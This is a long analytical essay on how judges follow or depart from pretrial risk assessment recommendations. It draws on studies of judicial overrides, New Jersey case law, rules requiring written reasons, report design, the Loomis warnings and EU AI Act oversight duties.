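Statewide averages hide large differences between judges. The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges released people whom the instrument recommended for release. About 15% of judges followed those recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

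Judges often departed from the recommendations because they counted criminal history or the grade of the charge more heavily against a person than the instrument did. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation between judges unexplained.

Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Yet Anwar and colleagues found no difference in recidivism between the defendants assigned to the two groups. If the stricter judges had identified dangerous defendants from their files, their cases should have led to fewer new crimes. This comparison is fair only if both groups of judges received similar defendants, which is uncertain because a judge's area helps predict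 departures from the recommendations.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested the quality of departures more directly, using pretrial decisions made in one city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a score, a recommendation and reports on the information behind them. They also had information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health.

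A strict judge and a lenient judge will have different rates of misconduct among the people they release, even if both are equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 140 of them, or 20%, miss court or commit a crime. The researchers estimate what would have happened if she had released the 700 people with the lowest scores instead. If 123 of those people, or 17.6%, would have missed court or committed a crime, the algorithm would have done better by 2.4 percentage points.

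That was the average gap. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released.

According to NBER, the stronger and weaker judges differed little in demographics, politics or length of service, but more of the weaker judges had a background in law enforcement. In a survey, the weaker judges seemed to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. The stronger judges said they considered factors the algorithm did not, such as drug use and whether the person could afford bail.

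Judges' accounts of themselves deserve some caution, but the case records are consistent with them. The researchers collected further facts from case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a statistical model made it better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. The stronger judges were much less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

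After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released fewer people over their next few work periods. At its lowest, their release rate was about 12 percentage points below normal. The stronger judges showed no such drop.

This is the best evidence from court records that some judges assess cases independently. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the stronger judges responded to U, the relevant facts that the instrument lacks, while the weaker ones responded partly to ε, the noise. Both groups departed from recommendations, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them.

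Only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, or 10%, beat the algorithm, and a few would have done so by luck even if none had any special skill. Luck is a less convincing explanation, though, because the stronger judges used extra information. The study does not show that they spent longer on each case. They may have read more or known which line of the report to look at.

### Results from many courts

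Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, in which Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies. After courts adopted risk instruments, the odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio of 0.63 means that the odds after adoption were 0.63 times the odds before. At that ratio, a court that had jailed 50% of defendants would jail about 39%, and one that had jailed 20% would jail about 14%.

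A fall from 50% to 39% would matter to any jail, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt an instrument because they already want to jail fewer people, so some of the decline might have happened without it. In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that the instruments affected racial groups differently, and they also reported a shortage of good studies.

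Research from Florida tends to agree with the Kentucky result. Picard and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Copp and others that found no lasting reduction in pretrial detention, mainly because judges overrode the recommendations. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* examines incarceration and inequity in Broward County, Florida.

### Whether departures rule out a shortcut

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk instruments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They go further and write that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance, or judges treating automated systems as cognitive shortcuts." They base this on the small effects in Dane County, high override rates, and the declining influence of scores in Virginia.

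The conclusion about decisions is fairly well supported, except that the increase of 10 to 15 points in Kentucky is too large to call modest, even if it later faded. The review cites neither Albright's study nor Stevenson's work on Kentucky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically and may have missed relevant studies.

Frequent departures don't show that a judge never uses the score as a shortcut. Suppose a judge has 100 cases. She is running late for 30 of them and accepts the recommendation without opening the file. She reads the other 70 properly and departs from the recommendation in 35. Her departure rate is 35%, which looks like independence, although she used the score as a shortcut in 30 cases. Judge Brown described this kind of mixed use when he said he turned to the score if he was unprepared.

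A judge can also depart from a score by taking a different shortcut. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial services' release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. That high rate did not show independent assessment, because the county's hearing officers usually followed the bail schedule instead.

Picard and colleagues similarly argue that judges in general, with little time and information, fall back on intuition and mental shortcuts, and that heavy pretrial caseloads probably make this worse. On that view, many overrides result from haste.

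Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in research on automation bias, workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and they call for studies of how judges' overrides change over time. Ordinary court records could support one such study, because they usually show how many cases each judge heard on a given day. If judges use scores as a shortcut when rushed, their decisions should match the recommendations more closely on crowded days and respond less to facts that the score omits. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the mix of cases between days, since a Monday session may include everyone arrested over the weekend.

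## Court rules and procedures that push judges towards or away from the score

Courts can decide which documents a judge must consider, when she has to explain her decision and what she sees first. These rules change how much work it takes to follow a score or depart from it. Researchers have rarely measured the effect of any single rule, because courts usually adopt several at once along with a new instrument. New Jersey is the most useful example, since its higher courts have ruled on several of these rules.

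### A duty to consider the score

New Jersey judges must consider a recommendation against release and may rely heavily on it, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018). Considering it takes almost no time, because high scores appear prominently at the start of the report. But under the statute, judges "may" take into account the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and other facts. A judge with two minutes therefore has to look at the recommendation and can more easily skip the police account, although an appeals court can reverse her for ignoring relevant factors.

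Virginia's sentencing instrument for drug and property offenders is only advisory. *Judging Risk* reports that in 2016 the instrument rated 46% of eligible offenders as low risk, which qualified them for an alternative to the usual sentence. Judges gave an alternative sentence to 42% of that group. One judge reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Requiring judges to consider the score would make this judge look at it but probably wouldn't change the judge's opinion of it. Most of the judges surveyed also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, so some may have accepted the score but had nowhere to send the offender.

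No study in this literature isolates the effect of requiring judges to consider a risk score. Kentucky's 2011 law imposed that requirement but also made release without money bail the default, and the resulting change in judges' decisions partly faded.

### Extra weight for the recommendation

In contrast to Kentucky's default of release, New Jersey tried a rule that favored detention. Before the state's new bail system began in 2017, a committee of its Supreme Court wanted to avoid lengthy detention hearings, and most members favored presuming detention for more crimes than the statute did. A court rule could not do that, so the committee proposed letting judges treat a recommendation against release as *prima facie* evidence, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side answers it. The Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected, but the court adopted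 the rule.

The case of Hassan Travis shows the flaw in the rule that let a judge treat a recommendation against release as enough to overcome the legal presumption of release before trial. Travis had no convictions, no missed court dates and the lowest possible score, 1 out of 6, on both scales. The police had charged him with first-degree robbery, which triggers a recommendation against release whatever the scores are. In his case, the rule would have given extra weight to the charge and none to the prediction.

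Some judges did use the rule, though not always by itself. In an appeal published by New Jersey Courts, Judge McBride found the recommendation sufficient to overcome the presumption of release, but also considered the offense and the evidence. The judge in Travis's case listed the recommendation as one of six reasons for detaining him.

The Supreme Court removed the rule in 2018. It held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for the few crimes where the statute presumes detention. The justices also said the rule accomplished little in practice, because judges were making adequate findings in a reasonable time without relying on it heavily. This suggests the rule, which was meant to save time, had saved little, but the court gave no timings. Prosecutors asked to keep the rule for recommendations based on high scores. The court refused,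 partly because applying it to only some recommendations would cause mistakes.

The legislature brought part of it back in 2022. Grant (2022) explains in *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to New Jersey's courts, that pretrial services must now recommend against release for certain gun crimes. Judges may again treat that recommendation as *prima facie* evidence if they find probable cause that the person committed the crime. Prosecutors must still prove that detention is necessary. These recommendations are not based on risk scores, so a judge who accepts one is following the legislature's policy on guns.

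Recommendations elsewhere also depend heavily on the charge. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* (Lowder, Kamara and Kent, 2023) examined the frameworks of 29 Indiana counties and found that they gave the charge more weight than the risk assessment. It estimates that, at typical rates of agreement between judges' decisions and the recommendations, the assessment would explain only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions. A rule that makes recommendations harder to reject may therefore increase the charge's influence more than the score's.

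### Reasons only for departures

The New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require a judge whose release order departs from the recommendation to explain why in that order. The New Jersey Supreme Court enforced this requirement in *State v. Baker* (2017), sending a case back because the trial judge had rejected a recommendation to detain without a written explanation.

If judges must give written reasons only when they depart from the score's recommendation, agreeing with it saves time. Suppose each explanation takes 3 minutes for the judge with 160 minutes and 40 cases. If she departs from ten recommendations, she spends 30 minutes writing and has 3.25 minutes for each case instead of 4. She may follow a recommendation she slightly doubts to save time for the next file, which would raise the agreement rate. She may also stop looking for facts that would give her a reason to depart, and so read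 less of each file.

The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023) requires judges to give written reasons for every detention, which makes the state's rules less one-sided than they first appear.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Written explanation under these two statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended conditions | No |
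| Release | Release on different conditions | Yes, for the departure |
| Release | Detention | Yes, as for every detention |
| No release | Release | Yes, for the departure |
| No release | Detention | Yes, as for every detention |

A judge can avoid the paperwork in only one of the five combinations. If she thinks Mr. Reed's monthly phone calls are pointless, she must explain why she is leaving them out, so ordering them is easier. But if pretrial services had recommended against his release, she would have to write something whether she released or detained him.

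The duty to explain can still work against the statute's presumption of release. Justice Albin pointed out in *Mercedes* that, despite this presumption, judges must explain a decision to release someone like Travis. He hoped the judiciary would reconsider the framework that produces such recommendations.

Judges may feel a similar pressure even without a rule. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), a report by the behavioral design organization ideas42, suggests that judges may feel they need reasons to depart from the prosecutor's request but not to agree with it. Where prosecutors usually ask for bail, requiring judges to give reasons for rejecting a release recommendation could offset some of that pressure.

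There is also good reason to make judges explain departures, because some are mistakes. Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over heroin. In the heroin case, pretrial services scored him 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of a new arrest, and recommended against release. The trial judge noticed that the assessment counted the shooting as a pending charge, although the police had arrested Mercedes for both on the same day. The judge said pretrial services would have recommended release if the shooting had not been counted that way.

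The Supreme Court agreed that the assessment was wrong and suggested that an incorrect arrest date might have caused the error. But it found fault with the judge's other reasons. He had counted two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates and cited problems with the victim's identification of Mercedes without describing them. The court sent the case back for a new decision. Because the trial judge had explained his decision, the justices could tell which of his reasons for rejecting the recommendation were sound.

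That is a strong reason to require explanations, but it applies equally when judges agree. If a judge had accepted the mistaken pending charge without comment, a higher court would have been much less likely to notice it. Neither *Baker* nor *Mercedes* shows how the duty to explain affects judges' time or their overall agreement rate, because New Jersey introduced it together with the rest of its bail reform.

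### Tracking each judge's departures

A court can also count how often each judge departs from the recommendation and ask the outliers to explain why. Forsyth County, North Carolina, collected these figures for its magistrates, who set the first release conditions after an arrest. The county considered an algorithmic risk score but chose a checklist of facts about the defendant and the offense, so its results concern departures from a checklist's recommendation rather than from a risk score.

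Vaske and Smith (2020), in *Bail Reform in North Carolina Judicial District 21*, report that magistrates departed from the checklist's recommendation in 19% of 1,077 cases from July to September 2020. For the least serious misdemeanors, individual magistrates required a secured bond, which generally means money or property up front, in anywhere from 0% to 61% of their cases. Vaske and Smith acknowledge that differences between cases may justify some of this variation, but say that magistrates who are far from the group average may need coaching.

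Chance could also explain much of the range, because half of the 18 magistrates had fewer than 15 of these misdemeanor cases. If a magistrate with exactly the group's average tendency, a secured bond in 24% of cases, handled 14 cases, the observed rate would usually fall between 7% and 43% by chance alone. A supervisor who coached everyone above 40% would therefore sometimes coach magistrates whose underlying tendency was only average.

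Once a court has the data, tracking how often a judge agrees with the score takes hardly any of her time, but it could change how she uses her time. The quickest way for her to improve her agreement rate is to agree more often, which she can do without reading the case file. She could also get around the target, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did with their limit on overrides, by following a release recommendation but adding a condition that the defendant is unlikely to meet.

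Better monitoring would sample both decisions that follow the recommendation and decisions that depart from it, and check each against the case file. A judge would then have as much to explain after following a recommendation based on another person's record as after departing from one without a reason. Checking files would take reviewers far longer than counting departures. Vaske and Smith did not compare magistrates with and without monitoring, so their figures cannot show whether monitoring changed any decisions.

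### Training and the layout of the report

From 2017 to 2019, ideas42 helped New York City redesign its release assessment so that judges would use it more. Its staff interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defense lawyers. They found that judges might ignore the assessment, or read it and disregard the recommendation. Judges said they had too little time to read the whole report, and many wanted simpler formatting.

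The old report was a dense page of personal details with a recommendation that was easy to miss. Because many judges flipped through their papers from the bottom right corner, ideas42 advised putting the recommendation at the bottom of the page and giving it more space. It also suggested giving the chance of return as "87 out of 100" people instead of a percentage, and listing the details behind each factor. In the sample report, a man lost three of his 25 points because of a pending case.

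These changes could have opposite effects on how much a judge reads. A prominent recommendation makes it easier to decide without reading the details, while the list of factors makes it easier to notice an error, such as a case listed as pending that ended last month. ideas42 also proposed making the recommendation seem as reliable as possible by emphasizing that it drew on millions of past cases and that outside researchers had checked it. That might persuade a skeptical judge to look at the report, but it could also discourage her from checking whether the answers are right in a particular case.

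The share of people recommended for release on recognizance rose from about 35% under the old assessment to 88% under the new one because of the new formula and cutoffs, not the layout. New York's bail law changed in January 2020, the same month the new report came into use, so simply comparing decisions before and after cannot show whether the redesign worked. The city could have tested the layout by printing the same score and recommendation in the old format for a random half of cases. Practice files with a deliberate error could also show which format makes mistakes easier to notice.

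Unlike layout, which may save judges time, training takes up their time, and one course may not be enough. Forsyth County held a training event in December 2019 and gave judges feedback on their forms in early 2020, but in a sample from March to September 2020, judges filled in only 53% of the forms completely. Vaske and Smith suggest more training, though local officials said one step on the form was confusing, and fixing that step may be easier.

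### Weighing other evidence and arguments

New Jersey's main safeguard is the hearing, where the judge can weigh the recommendation against the charge, the evidence and the person's circumstances. In *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) studied these hearings through observations, interviews with lawyers and data from over 560 cases. She found that judges did not strictly follow either the score or the recommendation. Their decisions depended partly on whether the two conflicted, as they did for Travis, and on how the lawyers interpreted the difference.

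Some lawyers disputed the answers or the calculation in a particular defendant's assessment. Others accepted the calculation but argued that the judge should not use it in that way. In the rare cases where lawyers made neither argument, the usual patterns in judges' decisions appeared less often. This suggests that the lawyers' arguments matter, though those cases may have differed in other ways. It also suggests that a safeguard written for judges depends heavily on whether the defense lawyer has had time to read the assessment.

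Robson also warns that lawyers can use the same arguments to undo a reform. The hearing that lets a defender expose a wrong high score also lets a prosecutor persuade a judge to disregard a well-founded low one.

This safeguard takes more time than checking a score, because both lawyers speak and the judge has to make findings. In Illinois, where the law also requires a full hearing before detention, the typical detention hearing lasted 10 to 30 minutes. The New Jersey Supreme Court said that individual detention hearings had not required extended court time, but it gave no figure. No court in these studies has randomly varied whether judges must weigh other evidence.

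### The *Loomis* warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges, as the Harvard Law Review explains in its comment *State v. Loomis*. The warning must state, among other things, that the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret and that the scores come from data about groups.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who were shown 50 past cases and asked whether each defendant should get bail. The warnings changed how likely participants thought a new crime was and how confident they felt, but did not change their bail decisions or help them identify the defendants who reoffended within two years. Using plainer language or telling participants that the predictions had low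 accuracy made no real difference.

The researchers found a clear effect only when they combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers. Participants then followed the advice less often, but they were more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth.

A general warning that COMPAS makes mistakes may fail because it doesn't help the judge tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. A note that two of the defendant's convictions have the same case number would be more useful, because the judge could check it.

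The experiment did not test how the warning affects sentences in Wisconsin. It took place outside court, with participants who were not judges and who decided on bail rather than sentences. A judge with years of experience might use the warning better, or might stop noticing a paragraph that appears in every report. Reading the warning takes less than a minute, so little time is lost even if it has no effect. The main danger is that officials treat it as a substitute for giving judges more time or better information.

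### Reasons for every decision

If a court required judges to give reasons for agreeing with the score as well as for departing from it, they would no longer have an incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork, but the explanations could take up much of their time. In the earlier example, a 3-minute explanation in all 40 cases would take 120 of the judge's 160 minutes and leave one minute to read and hear each case. A 1-minute form would leave three minutes per case.

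The time needed to write opinions has already influenced the law. *Judging Risk* describes how a federal appeals court declined to require Harris County, Texas, to write an opinion whenever it denied release or bail, which would have meant 50,000 opinions a year. At 3 minutes each, those opinions would take 2,500 hours.

Magistrates and judges in Forsyth County complete a short form whenever they set release conditions, but Vaske and Smith show that the county requires reasons only for secured bonds and for departures from the recommendation. An official who follows a recommendation to release someone on a written promise doesn't have to give any reasons. As under New Jersey's rules, agreeing with a lenient recommendation therefore takes the least work.

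Officials did not always give the required reasons. In a sample of 374 forms completed by judges, about 25 showed a departure that the judge had not explained. If judges departed in about a third of the sampled cases, as they did that summer, roughly one departure in five had no explanation. A court that relied on these forms to check judges' reasoning would miss those cases and most of the cases in which judges agreed to release.

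Vaske and Smith did not measure how long the forms took or whether officials read more before completing them. A judge can also decide first and find a reason afterwards. The form would be better evidence of independent assessment if it required one fact from the file that the recommendation was not based on, though thin files would sometimes contain no such fact.

### Recording a provisional view first

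A judge could instead read the file and record a provisional decision to release or detain, perhaps with her own estimate of the risk, before seeing the score and making her final decision. This should weaken anchoring, and it would let the court see how often the score changed her mind.

Ticking a box takes perhaps 20 seconds, or about 13 minutes over 40 cases, but the judge must first read the file, which is a larger burden. A judge who receives the file as the defendant walks in would have to read it while everyone waits, or would tick a box based on the charge alone. The procedure protects independent assessment only if the court gives the judge the file early enough to read it before the hearing.

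The judge's first answer could also make her stubborn. If she wrote "detain," she may look for reasons to dismiss a low score that should have changed her mind. If the record is public, she may also fear having to explain why she released someone she first wanted to jail. Keeping the provisional answers confidential, and using them only for research and training, would reduce that fear.

ideas42 reports that New York judges often form an impression from the papers and the courtroom before the arraignment begins, then use new information to build reasons for or against it. Recording that impression would therefore not be a big change for them, as long as the assessment stayed out of the first set of papers. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the *Loomis* warnings did not affect bail decisions whether or not participants had first decided without the prediction. This says little about whether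 deciding first makes people rely less on the prediction itself. None of the court studies described here tested the procedure.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) suggests a related design in which the software responds to the user and offers advice only when it is likely to help. The design was tested in a large experiment, not in a court. A court version might show the score only when it conflicts with the judge's provisional decision. She would spend no time on scores that agree with her, but she would soon learn that a missing score means agreement, and any mistake she shared with the instrument would go unnoticed.

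### Human oversight in international rules

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is unclear whether a simple points formula such as the PSA would count as an AI system under the Act.

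These duties will not apply to uses such as this one until December 2, 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for courts also call for human oversight, but they are not binding.

The Act requires "support" for judges who oversee a system. That might include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. A court could assign a well-trained judge with full authority to override every score and still give her 40 cases in 160 minutes, or 4 minutes per case. Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms well even under good conditions, which a judge with 4 minutes per case does not have. Allowing 5 minutes per case would mean hearing 32 cases in the session instead of 40, or paying for 25%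 more judge time.
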